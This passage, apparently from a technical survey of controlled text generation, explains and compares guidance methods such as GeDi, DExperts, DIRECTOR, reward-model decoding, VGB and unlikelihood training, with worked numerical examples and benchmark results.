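The last column matches the scores of the hospital's original classifier, so at strength 1 the guided probabilities are the same as before, with *bruise* at 0.61. GeDi needs two runs to compute these scores, whether the vocabulary has four words or 100,000.

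These scores describe the text that GeDi's small model would write. They average 0.5 when weighted by that model's word probabilities, and 0.5 was the chance of a plain report before the word was chosen. The average drops to 0.395 when the hospital generator's probabilities are used instead. GeDi therefore has the same weakness as a future discriminator trained on human text.

Krause and colleagues depart from Bayes' rule in several ways. After a long prefix, the odds can become so extreme that no single word matters. At 99 to 1 in favor of a plain report, the chance of a plain report is still 0.92 after *hematoma* and 0.997 after *bruise*, so guidance at strength 1 would hardly distinguish the two words. GeDi divides the log-probabilities by the number of tokens so far, which Krause and colleagues found more robust for texts of varying length. But each new token then changes an average instead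 of a sum, so its influence shrinks as the text grows. This may be one reason for GeDi's high guidance strength, which was 30 in Liu and colleagues' tests. GeDi also removes some of the tokens with the lowest label scores.

Training combines the usual language-model loss with a classification loss, which penalises the model when Bayes' rule, applied to its own probabilities, favors the wrong label:

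loss = λ × language-model loss + (1 − λ) × classification loss

The classification loss helped with news topics. With λ at 0.8, a separate classifier judged 74% of the texts to be on topic, compared with 61% for language-model training alone. The loss made little difference to toxicity. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), human raters gave GPT-2 XL an average of 1.45 without steering, 1.17 with the combined loss and 1.13 with the language-model loss alone.

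Dividing one probability by the other cancels whatever the two kinds of text have in common. A word like "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative film reviews, so its ratio is close to 1 and guidance barely affects it. Krause and colleagues trained their sentiment model on film reviews and had it continue the openings of book chapters. Raters thought 55% to 65% of the continuations resembled film reviews when the small model wrote the text itself, compared with 2% to 16% when it guided GPT-2 XL.

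DExperts uses the same ratio but doesn't convert it into a probability. It combines the generator with an expert, a language model fine-tuned on text with the label, and an anti-expert, which is fine-tuned on text without it. At each step, all three models read the prefix and produce logits:

new logits = generator's logits + α × (expert's logits − anti-expert's logits)

This is equivalent to

P(x | prefix) × (P⁺(x | prefix) / P⁻(x | prefix))^α

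With the probabilities in the table, the ratios are 0.11 for *hematoma*, 4 for *bruise*, 0.67 for *fracture* and 9 for *break*. At α = 1, the guided probabilities are 0.03, 0.66, 0.06 and 0.25. *Break* gets more than twice the 0.11 it had under ordinary guidance because DExperts in effect multiplies by the odds of a plain report, which rise from 4 to 9 as its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9. *Break* overtakes *bruise* once α passes about 2.2, whereas ordinary guidance needed a strength above 15. The ratio also leaves out the odds built up by the prefix, so the guidance doesn't weaken once the text clearly has the label.

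Such a strong push could favor words that make no sense in context, so DExperts uses the generator's probabilities to remove unlikely tokens before it adds the other two models' logits. Liu and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which would remove *break* from the hospital's list however high the expert scored it.

For toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked. At α = 2, with an expert and anti-expert about the size of GeDi's model, 12.5% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation, compared with 21.7% for GeDi, and perplexity was 32.5, compared with 60.0. About 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text were enough to match GeDi's toxicity level. Using only an anti-expert, with the generator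 as the expert, lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 19.1% but raised perplexity to 52.0.

Sitdikov and colleagues later reported better results for CAIF than for DExperts. CAIF produced toxic continuations for 3.3% of prompts, compared with 7.5% for DExperts, as measured by a different toxicity classifier. Its perplexity was 15.0, compared with 32.4. However, CAIF sampled from only 20 tokens. With the same limit, DExperts had a perplexity of 20.2 and produced toxic continuations for 6.4% of prompts. The limit therefore accounts for about 70% of the difference in perplexity but much less of the difference in toxicity.

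### A classifier head inside the generator

GeDi and DExperts run additional language models alongside the generator. DIRECTOR, the system that Arora and colleagues built, adds only a second output layer. The generator's core processes the prefix once and passes the result to two such layers, called heads. The first is the ordinary language-model head, which produces the logits. The second also produces one number s for every token in the vocabulary, but it applies a sigmoid function to each number separately:

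sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The result for *bruise* is an estimate of P(label | prefix, *bruise*). Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, but sigmoid outputs are independent, so *bruise* and *break* can both score 0.9. The classifier head has a row of weights for each word, so it can score all the candidates in a single calculation without taking them as input.

Training uses ordinary text for the first head and labelled text for the second, in alternating batches. Both kinds of batch also update the shared core. The joint loss is

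loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) + γ × (−log P(label | x₁ … xₜ))

Arora and colleagues apply the second term at each labelled position, and γ sets its weight. If only the text as a whole has a label, every token gets that label. To generate text, the program combines the two heads' outputs with the usual guidance formula:

P(x | prefix) × P(label | prefix, x)^γ

The exponent γ is the guidance strength, which an operator can change after training.

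The head has an output for every possible next token, but each position in a labelled text trains only one of them. Suppose the training data contains "The scan shows a bruise", labelled plain. After "The scan shows a", the classification loss has a target for the *bruise* output but none for *fracture* or any other token, because the label applies only to the text that continues with *bruise*. *Fracture* gets a label only when it appears in another text, perhaps after a very different prefix. Until then, its output can take almost any value. If that value happened to be 0.99, guidance would favor *fracture* even though no label supported it.

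Arora and colleagues' remedy, explicit label normalisation, adds a penalty that pulls all the other outputs at each position toward 0.5:

mean of (P(label | prefix, x) − 0.5)² over all tokens x other than the actual next one

Tokens that the data doesn't cover then get a neutral score. At strength 1, compared with one of these tokens, a word with a score near 1 gets about twice the weight and a word with a score of 0.1 gets a fifth. A suitable but rare word is therefore at a disadvantage against a familiar one. In Arora and colleagues' test of replies to toxic messages, the penalty still raised the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 90.3% to 93.3%.

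### Rewards for individual tokens

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, returned to a separate scoring model but reduced the cost of each run. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read from left to right and predict a reward between 0 and 1 after every token. For a text of l tokens with a true reward r̂, the training loss is

Σ t × (rₜ − r̂)² / Σ t, with t running from 1 to l

The reward model's prediction after token t is rₜ. As in FUDGE, every prefix gets the finished text's score, but later prefixes count for more, which makes sense because they contain more evidence. Generation is also similar to FUDGE's. The program scores the k most probable tokens and adds β times the reward to each one's logit. The reward model caches its computation for the prefix, so it processes only one new token per candidate.

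Because the reward itself is added, rather than its logarithm, equal differences in reward always have equal effects. At β = 100, a difference of 0.01 multiplies a token's relative probability by e, or 2.7. With β = 100 and k = 20, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from GPT-2 Large fell from 25.7% to 0.5%, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7. At β = 300, the share was 0.1% and perplexity was 20.0. The same reward model worked less well on LLaMA, a 2023 family of larger models. At β = 100, the share for LLaMA 65B fell from 21.5% to only 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suggest that the rewards are distorted because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from GPT-2, and they recommend building the reward model from a small model in the generator's own family.

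Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, removed the need for separate runs per candidate by making the reward model a language model. They define the reward of a complete answer y to a prompt as a sum of log-probabilities:

reward(y) = Σ log P_r(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term serves as the reward for one token, and a single run gives the rewards for the whole vocabulary. The training data consists of pairs of answers in which one is better. The loss for each pair is

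−log sigmoid(β_r × (reward of better answer − reward of worse answer))

If the better answer scores −40 and the worse one −60, a β_r of 0.05 gives sigmoid(1) = 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Widening the gap lowers the loss. The decoding rule is

P(x | prefix) × P_r(x | prefix)^(1/β)

This resembles DExperts without the anti-expert, except that the reward model is trained to score one answer above another, not just to imitate good text.

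Xu and colleagues prove that this form doesn't restrict which rewards a model can express. Any reward for complete answers equals the log-probability of some distribution, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the best policy. But the proof covers only complete answers, and the token-by-token decoding rule doesn't generally reproduce the best policy.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter generator from 2023, GPT-4 compared GenARM's answers with those of ARGS, the earlier method that scores fragments with a model meant for complete answers. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers in 65% of comparisons and ARGS's in 26%. Against a generator fine-tuned on the same preferences with DPO, a standard training method, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also steered a 70-billion-parameter generator, closing more than 70% of the gap in win rate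 between the original generator and its DPO version without training the generator itself.

To balance several preferences, GenARM multiplies in one reward model for each, with its own exponent. A hospital could use one for plainness and another for brevity, but it would have to run both at every step. *PARM* (2025) replaced them with a single reward model. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, also use one model but change how it takes in the preferences. The user sets weights such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the model combines vectors that represent the two goals in those proportions. From the result it computes numbers that rescale and shift its internal features:

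new features = (1 + scale) × shared features + shift

The decoding rule stays the same, except that P_r now also depends on the weights. With three preferences and a 7-billion-parameter reward model steering a 13-billion-parameter generator, UniARM took 8.69 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while GenARM's three separate models took 18.61 seconds. PARM was as fast as UniARM but scored lower on one measure of how well a method covers the possible trade-offs, with 119.2 against UniARM's 125.6. GenARM scored 97.4.

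### Diffusion language models

Guidance can also steer models that don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and fills them in, often choosing the position where it is most confident. At each step it produces logits for every blank position, and guidance adds a vector to them:

guided logits = model's logits + guidance vector

To compute the vector, the program fills the remaining blanks with provisional guesses so that a reward model can score a complete text, then takes the gradient of the reward with respect to the logits. As in PPLM, one gradient gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each generated token requires a forward and a backward pass through the reward model.

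Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, reduced this cost by using one guidance vector for up to eight tokens. They found that the vector stays useful as the model fills in positions where it is confident, but the logits do not. Words chosen together from the same logits may not fit together, and guidance raised the share of prompts that led to at least one clashing pair from 58% to 90%. FastGuide therefore recomputes the logits approximately after each new token and postpones any token whose probability falls too low. On two models and three benchmarks, it was 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than computing guidance for every token, and its reward scores were within 0.75 points of that method's.

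### Speed and access

GeDi (Krause et al.) and DExperts (Liu et al.) both report timings against PPLM, but in different units. GeDi reports seconds per token with GPT-2 XL as the generator, while DExperts reports seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens with GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Seconds per token (Krause and colleagues) | Seconds per continuation (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered generator | 0.060 | 0.094 |
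| DExperts, small | – | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium | – | 0.240 |
| GeDi | 0.095 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large | – | 0.334 |
| PPLM | 3.116 | 25.39 |

Krause and colleagues reported that GeDi was more than 30 times faster than PPLM, and Liu and colleagues found it about 90 times faster. GeDi took 1.6 times as long as the unsteered generator in the first test and 2.9 times as long in the second. One likely reason for the difference is that the first test used GPT-2 XL, which is twice the size of the GPT-2 Large used in the second, so the same scoring model added relatively less work.

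Most methods add proportionally little computation when the generator is much larger. Deng and Raffel calculated the number of arithmetic operations but did not time them. With GPT-2 Large, GeDi needs 1.9 times as many operations as the unsteered generator, DExperts 3.0 times and Reward-Augmented Decoding 3.4 times. With LLaMA 65B, these methods need only 1% to 3% more operations than the unsteered generator. PPLM needs four times as many with either generator, even assuming just one update per token, because its updates run through the generator itself. Real overheads may be higher, since Deng and Raffel note that storing the reward model's computations for every candidate uses memory and slows generation.

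For many users, the deciding factor is how much access they have to the generator.

| Method | Extra work per token | Access to the generator | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIF | Up to 100 classifier runs | Top logits | Not needed |
| PPLM | 3 to 10 forward and backward passes through the generator | Weights and activations | Classifier must fit the generator's activations |
| GeDi | Two runs of a small language model | Logits | Needed |
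| DExperts | One run each of expert and anti-expert | Logits | Needed |
| DIRECTOR | One extra output layer | Weights, for training | Built in |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | One short run per candidate | Top logits | Not needed, but helps |
| GenARM | One reward-model run per preference | Logits | Needed |
| UniARM | One reward-model run | Logits | Needed |

Methods that combine two models' scores token by token need a shared vocabulary, so that each score refers to the same token in both models. They can work with only some of the probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's commercial service, which returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about the same as when they steered GPT-2.

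## Where token-by-token guidance fails

These methods all score unfinished text. The scores may be uninformative, and small errors in them can build up. Guidance that is too strong can badly degrade the text, and the classifier's biases can carry over into it.

### Scores for unfinished text

Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete answers, with a loss like GenARM's that falls as the better answer's reward rises relative to the worse one's. Because this loss doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes, a reward model trained this way can give them any values, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. In their extreme example, the model gives every complete answer the right reward and every prefix zero. Adding these rewards to the logits would change nothing until the last token. The hospital's reward model could rank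 finished reports perfectly and still give the same score to "The scan shows a hematoma" and "The scan shows a bruise".

The theorem describes what training permits, which may differ from what trained models do. ARGS, which uses a reward model of this kind, has a mixed record. In Hu and colleagues' tests on general instructions, it did worse than no steering. But in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), ARGS with a strong recent reward model raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 84.0% to 92.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 44.1% to 51.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. That reward model's prefix scores evidently carried useful information, even though the loss didn't require them to.

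Rashid and colleagues' fix, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both answers in a pair after the same number of tokens and trains the model to score the better answer's prefix higher. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores becomes the log-odds that an answer starting with one will beat an answer starting with the other. The result still doesn't match a single target distribution over whole texts, because each prefix length has its own target.

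PARGS was tested on Reddit summaries with GPT-2 Large, dialogue with Llama-2-7B and general instructions with Zephyr-7B. A separate reward model scored 100 outputs per method.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered generator | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
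| Best of ten samples | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO fine-tuning | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS clearly outperformed ARGS on summaries, but on dialogue the gap was less than one standard error. Picking the best of ten complete answers did much better on dialogue and instructions, but it added nine times the generator's own computation, while PARGS added about half the generator's computation with Llama-2-7B.

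A year later, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same team, showed a fault in PARGS with a counterexample that fits the hospital case. Suppose the best report starts with *hematoma* and explains it clearly, a decent report starts with *bruise*, and two poor reports start with *hematoma* and explain nothing. In the training data, the best report beats the decent one, and the decent one beats each of the poor ones. The *bruise* prefix wins two of the three comparisons, so PARGS scores it above the *hematoma* prefix, although the best report starts with *hematoma*. The scores depend on how often each prefix happens to appear in losing answers.

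They make a similar objection to Controlled Decoding, which scores a prefix by the average reward of the generator's continuations. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding prefers the prefix that can't lead to the best answer.

Their new method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best continuation:

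V(prefix) = max V(prefix, x) over all next tokens x

Training alternates between the usual loss on complete answers and a penalty for breaking this equation. The model is also fast because it scores the whole vocabulary in one run. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, FaRMA's average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. Generating 100 summaries took 5 minutes instead of about 30. On dialogue, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, a gap of about one standard error.

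Whether to score a prefix by its best continuation depends on the goal. Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the generator, because guidance is supposed to improve the generator. That makes sense for finding the single best text. But the target distribution keeps the generator's preferences by definition, so it matters how often the generator would go on to write something good. For the risky prefix, with a reward of 6 or −6, and the safe prefix, with a reward of 4, the exact logit corrections at τ = 1 are 5.3 and 4, which favors the risky prefix. At τ = 10, where steering is much weaker, they are 0.17 and 0.40, which favors the safe one. In this example, the plain average picks the wrong prefix only when steering is strong, and scoring by the maximum is the limiting case as τ approaches zero.

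### Errors that multiply with length

Even a scorer trained on the right prefixes makes small errors. To see what they do to a long text, write V̂ for the trained scores and S(prefix) for the average of the scores after each possible next token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Guidance divides by S at every step, so a three-token text gets the probability

P(text) × V̂(x₁)/S(start) × V̂(x₁x₂)/S(x₁) × V̂(x₁x₂x₃)/S(x₁x₂)

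Moving the denominators along by one place gives

P(text) × V̂(text)/S(start) × V̂(x₁)/S(x₁) × V̂(x₁x₂)/S(x₁x₂)

The last two ratios compare a prefix's score with the average score of its continuations. Each ratio is 1 when the scores are exact, but trained scores can move it away from 1. Every unfinished prefix contributes one ratio, and the ratios multiply. If the ratio is 1.02 at each of 200 prefixes, the text becomes about 52 times (1.02²⁰⁰) as probable as it should be, relative to a text whose ratios are all 1.

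Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. A hundred ratios of 1.02 and a hundred of 0.98 multiply to 0.96. If every score is 2% too high, the ratios don't change, because V̂ and S rise together. Errors are dangerous when they consistently favor one kind of text.

Rohatgi and colleagues show this with their toy generator of random a's, b's and c's, in which the label forbids c. Suppose the scorer is perfect except that its score is 10% too high whenever the text ends in a. Token-by-token guidance then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5. A text of 20 letters has 10.5 a's on average instead of 10, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A text of 10,000 letters has 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, and because the standard deviation of that count is only 50, guided texts and correct ones hardly overlap. Every text still has the label, but guidance no longer changes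 "as little else as possible". Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until the distributions are almost entirely different.

In another of their examples, the scorer is one token late. The generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, but in the target distribution 1 appears 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one token shorter. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, yet the guided generator still writes 1 only half the time, because the candidates 0 and 1 always get the same score. A hospital scorer might similarly register the damage from *hematoma* only when it reads the following word, when token-by-token guidance can no longer remove *hematoma*.

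One way to avoid the build-up is to design the scorer so that its ratios are always 1. Such a scorer is itself a language model. To score a new prefix, it multiplies the previous prefix's score by its own probability for the new token divided by the generator's. The average of these multipliers, weighted by the generator's probabilities, is always 1 because the scorer's own probabilities add up to 1. For these scorers, Rohatgi and colleagues' upper limit on the total error doesn't depend on the length of the text, while for others it grows in proportion to length. They think this explains an earlier finding that scorers built from language models steer individual tokens better than scorers that output a number directly, although they note that those built from language models may be harder to train.

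### Deleting tokens to correct errors

VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues' own repair, works with ordinary scorers. It extends a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 for a problem in theoretical computer science. At each step, the program either adds a token or deletes the last one. The options have these weights, which it rescales to add up to 1:

- add token x: P(x | prefix) × V̂(prefix, x)
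- delete the last token: V̂(prefix)

The weights for adding tokens are the same as in ordinary guidance, and they sum to S(prefix). The chance of deleting is therefore V̂/(V̂ + S), which depends on the same ratio that caused the errors to multiply. Suppose the hospital's scorer gives "The scan shows a bruise" 0.80, and the average score after the next word is also 0.80. The program then deletes *bruise* half the time. If the average is only 0.20, the first score was too optimistic, and the chance of deleting *bruise* rises to 0.80.

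Errors along the way don't distort the final distribution. Consider a prefix and a text that is one token longer. In the long run, the program moves between them equally often in each direction, with a frequency proportional to P(longer text) × V̂(longer text). The only way to reach a finished text is from the prefix just before it, so the program visits finished texts in proportion to

P(text) × V̂(text)

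This formula doesn't use prefix scores, so if the scores of finished texts are exact, the finished texts follow the target distribution. Errors in the prefix scores affect only how long the program takes.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every prefix score is within a fixed factor of the truth, the number of steps VGB needs grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, or with the square in a modified version. Rejection sampling can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with length. Even with perfect scores, VGB deletes a token half the time, so it moves back and forth before it finishes.

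When the scorer's errors are bounded only on average and finished texts have no exact score, the program is guaranteed only to give most texts in the target distribution a probability that isn't drastically too low. But a small average squared error, the usual measure of success in training, is not enough. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which a scorer does well on that measure but contains too little information for any algorithm to recover the target distribution.

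The experiments use a practical version that stops at the first finished text, which the proofs don't strictly cover. In the main experiment, a small language model trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets had to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. Round brackets were rare in its training data, so it usually failed. The scorer learned from 10,000 of the model's completions, and each method then generated 3,000 completions.

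| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered generator | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Highest-scoring of 8 sampled tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the highest-scoring token gave slightly more correct answers than VGB, but nearly all of them were repeats of the same few answers. Adding momentum to VGB makes it less likely to reverse direction, which eliminates most of the steps. But in a separate test of how closely the output matched the target distribution, VGB with momentum did no better than token-by-token guidance. Ordinary VGB came closer to the target than token-by-token guidance on all 12 bracket strings tested.

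VGB's advantage over rejection sampling was modest. Rejection sampling needed an average of 276 to 981 steps depending on the string, and VGB needed 315 to 508. VGB was faster on 10 of the 12 strings, but never by much more than a factor of two. Rejection sampling was still practical because the texts were only 17 tokens long and the generator succeeded in 1% to 10% of its attempts. VGB's advantage should be larger for longer texts and rarer labels.

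The evidence from ordinary language models is thinner. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, write test cases for a Python function. VGB reproduced the correct spread of lengths better than token-by-token guidance, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, and did about equally well on the types of data in the tests. The scorer used an average of the model's internal activations over all the tokens so far. When it used only the last token's activations, VGB was no longer more accurate.

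They also asked the model for a 32-token story without the letter e, which it managed unaided in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Blocking every token that contains an e produced a story about someone who "wants to buy two hamburgars". The program had started a word it couldn't finish correctly and couldn't go back to change it. For this task, VGB needed only a fixed estimate of how often the model makes a mistake, not a trained scorer. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's stories as more coherent across a broad range of values for that estimate.

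### Too much strength

Raising the guidance strength makes the label more likely, but beyond some point the text loses fluency. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2023) calls this "attribute collapse" and traces it to an imbalance in the label scores, with words typical of the label scoring far higher than the ordinary words that sentences need.

In one example, a program has to continue "The painting" with positive text. A language model trained on positive reviews gives *good* a probability of 0.10 and *of* 0.03, while one trained on negative reviews gives them 0.01 and 0.05. By Bayes' rule, as in GeDi, the chance of a positive text is 0.10/0.11 = 0.91 after *good* and 0.03/0.08 = 0.38 after *of*. At strength 1, guidance favors *good* over *of* by the ratio of these chances, 2.4. At strength 10, that ratio is raised to the tenth power, which is about 7,000. The program would then write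 "The painting good" even if the generator gave *of* a thousand times the probability of *good*.

At high guidance strengths, the output consists largely of words that express the target attribute. When steered toward negative text about a book, DExperts generated "Stupidity stupidity waste of effort stupid books Stupid waste of time". A sentiment classifier would still label this text as negative.

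Zhong and colleagues repair this by compressing the label models' probabilities before comparing them. They replace each probability p with −1/ln p, which keeps the order of the words but narrows the gaps. The positive model's values become 0.43 for *good* and 0.29 for *of*, and the negative model's become 0.22 and 0.33. The resulting scores are 0.67 and 0.46, so guidance at strength 10 favors *good* by a factor of about 40.

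The test used GPT-2 Medium and 1,500 texts of 50 tokens, half meant to be positive and half negative. A separate classifier checked the sentiment, and three people rated a sample for fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correct sentiment | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

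GeDi ran at strength 160 here, compared with 30 in Liu and colleagues' toxicity tests, so its result is a better example of collapse than of how GeDi performs at ordinary settings. Comparing Air-Decoding with and without the compression is more informative. As the strength rose, perplexity kept climbing without the compression but stayed within a stable range with it. The share of distinct two-word sequences within a text still fell slightly, from 61% at strength 10 to 55% at strength 140.

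To find out why, Zhong and colleagues made three lists of the top 200 tokens at each step, ranked by the generator, the label scores and the final guided probabilities. At high guidance strength without compression, only about 1% of the final list, or roughly two tokens, also appeared on both other lists and so suited both the sentence and the label. With compression, about 10% did, or 20 tokens.

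This doesn't fully explain the result. By their own example, compressed scores would still favor *good* over *of* by a factor of more than 10²² at strength 140, which they used for sentiment. They acknowledge that they haven't investigated the fundamental reason the method works. Compression also makes steering less effective in some tasks. When they steered away from toxicity, the uncompressed version produced less toxic, though less fluent, text.

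The problem persists with stronger generators. Jin and colleagues saw fluency drop sharply above their highest usable setting with a 72-billion-parameter model. Lin and Zhang tested SEA, a method that repeatedly adjusts the logits of a whole answer using the gradient of a reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored SEA's answers to requests for help at 7.34, below the 8.03 for unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lin and Zhang attribute the lower score to incoherent text.

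### Steering only at uncertain tokens

One response to both accumulating errors and excessive strength is to steer less often. Hu et al. and Sitdikov et al. both found that they could skip guidance at many steps with little or no loss. The averaging condition helps explain why. If the generator gives one token almost all the probability, that token makes up nearly the whole average, so its exact score must be almost the same as the prefix's and guidance would have little to change.

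Skipping steps also limits the damage from a poor scorer. If the scorer's error inflates a text's probability by 2% at each guided step, steering 40 of 200 tokens inflates it by a factor of 2.2, compared with 52 for steering all 200. But when steps are skipped, the scores no longer cancel from one step to the next, so even a perfect scorer would miss the target distribution slightly.

Lin and Zhang describe a 2025 method by Fei and colleagues in which a large untuned model generates text until its top token has a low probability. A small model trained to follow instructions then supplies a few tokens, and the large model continues from there. The large model generates most of the text, but the small one steers it where several continuations are plausible.

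Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, needs only a reward model. Like CAIF, it measures the generator's uncertainty by entropy. When entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to choose and insert one token, then lets the generator continue until the next uncertain point. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. Always taking the token the gradient ranks highest worked better than sampling one, because the gradients of large reward models are noisy. Lin and Zhang report that GGRO matches or beats earlier methods on safety, helpfulness and reasoning, with larger gains on an 8-billion-parameter generator than on a 3-billion-parameter one. GGRO still relies on a reward model to score unfinished answers. It needs fewer of these scores, but they are no more reliable.

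### Classifier mistakes that become generation mistakes

A classifier's mistake affects one text at a time when the classifier is used as a filter, but in guidance it shifts the probabilities at every step where it applies, and the guidance strength magnifies the shift. Suppose a generator is equally likely to use either of two harmless phrasings, one of them in African American English. A toxicity classifier wrongly treats the dialect as a sign of toxicity and gives that phrasing a 0.80 chance of being non-toxic, compared with 0.95 for the other. The guided generator then chooses the dialect phrasing 46% of the time at strength 1, 15% at strength 10, and less than 1% at strength 30.

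In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 with several methods, including PPLM and GeDi, and measured how well the resulting models handled different kinds of harmless text. All text became harder for the models to predict, but the effect was greater for African American English and for text that mentions minority groups. Stronger guidance widened the gap between dialects. They traced the problem to the training data, in which dialect features and the names of minority groups often occur in comments labelled toxic. A classifier can lower its training loss by treating them as evidence of toxicity.

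In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues also found that filtering training data, filtering outputs and steering with PPLM greatly improved automatic toxicity scores but made the models worse at covering text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the automatic scorer about the texts it still rated as highly toxic.

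This may be because more of the scorer's flags are wrong when toxic text is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, and the scorer flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. It flags 90 toxic and 45 harmless texts, so two thirds of its flags are right. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts and the error rates stay the same, it flags 9 toxic and about 50 harmless texts, so only about 15% of its flags are right. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

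The obvious fix is a better classifier, and newer reward models seem less prone to one kind of over-filtering. Lin and Zhang tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals. It refused 6.0% of them without steering, 4.0% with ARGS and 0.4% when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers. The reward model evidently didn't score refusals higher merely because a request sounded dangerous. But XSTest doesn't compare dialects, so these results don't show whether steering with current reward models still puts some groups' language at a disadvantage.

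## Unlikelihood training against rejected words

Unlikelihood training needs no scorer during generation. Instead, it adjusts the generator's weights in advance so that words it shouldn't produce get less probability.

Ordinary training minimises the likelihood loss, −log P(xₜ | prefix), where xₜ is the next token in the training text. If a report in the training data continues "The scan shows a" with *bruise*, the loss depends only on the probability of *bruise*. It is the same whether the remaining probability goes to *hematoma* or to *fracture*, so it can't penalise one wrong word more than another.

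### The loss and one training step

Welleck and colleagues add a term for negative candidates, the tokens that the model should not produce at a given step:

unlikelihood loss = −Σ log(1 − P(c | prefix)), summed over every negative candidate c

Each 1 − P is the chance that the model writes something other than c. The loss for one candidate is 0.01 when its probability is 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.9, and it has no upper limit as the probability approaches 1. The full loss for a step adds this penalty, with a weight α, to the usual one:

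loss = −log P(xₜ | prefix) − α × Σ log(1 − P(c | prefix))

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) also multiplies each candidate's term by a separate weight, so that training can penalize some words more than others.

Suppose the hospital rejects *hematoma* after "The scan shows a". The word has a probability p of 0.50, so the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − 0.50) = 0.69. Training lowers the loss by moving the logits in the direction that reduces it fastest. The rejected word's logit moves by −p, and the logit of any other word j moves by

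P(j | prefix) × p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.50, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 1, so each of the other logits rises by the word's own probability. A step of size 1 has this effect:

| Next word | Old probability | Change in logit | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.80 | 0.32 |
| bruise | 0.30 | +0.30 | 2.09 | 0.43 |
| fracture | 0.15 | +0.15 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
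| break | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The penalty doesn't specify a replacement, so *fracture* gains along with *bruise*. The likelihood loss does, by raising the probability of the word that comes next in the training report. If that word is *bruise*, a step on the likelihood loss alone raises its probability to 0.56 and lowers that of *hematoma* to 0.28. With the penalty added at α = 1, the same step results in 0.68 for *bruise* and 0.15 for *hematoma*.

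Real training changes logits indirectly, through much smaller changes to weights that every prefix shares, so penalising *hematoma* in one sentence also affects its probability in others.

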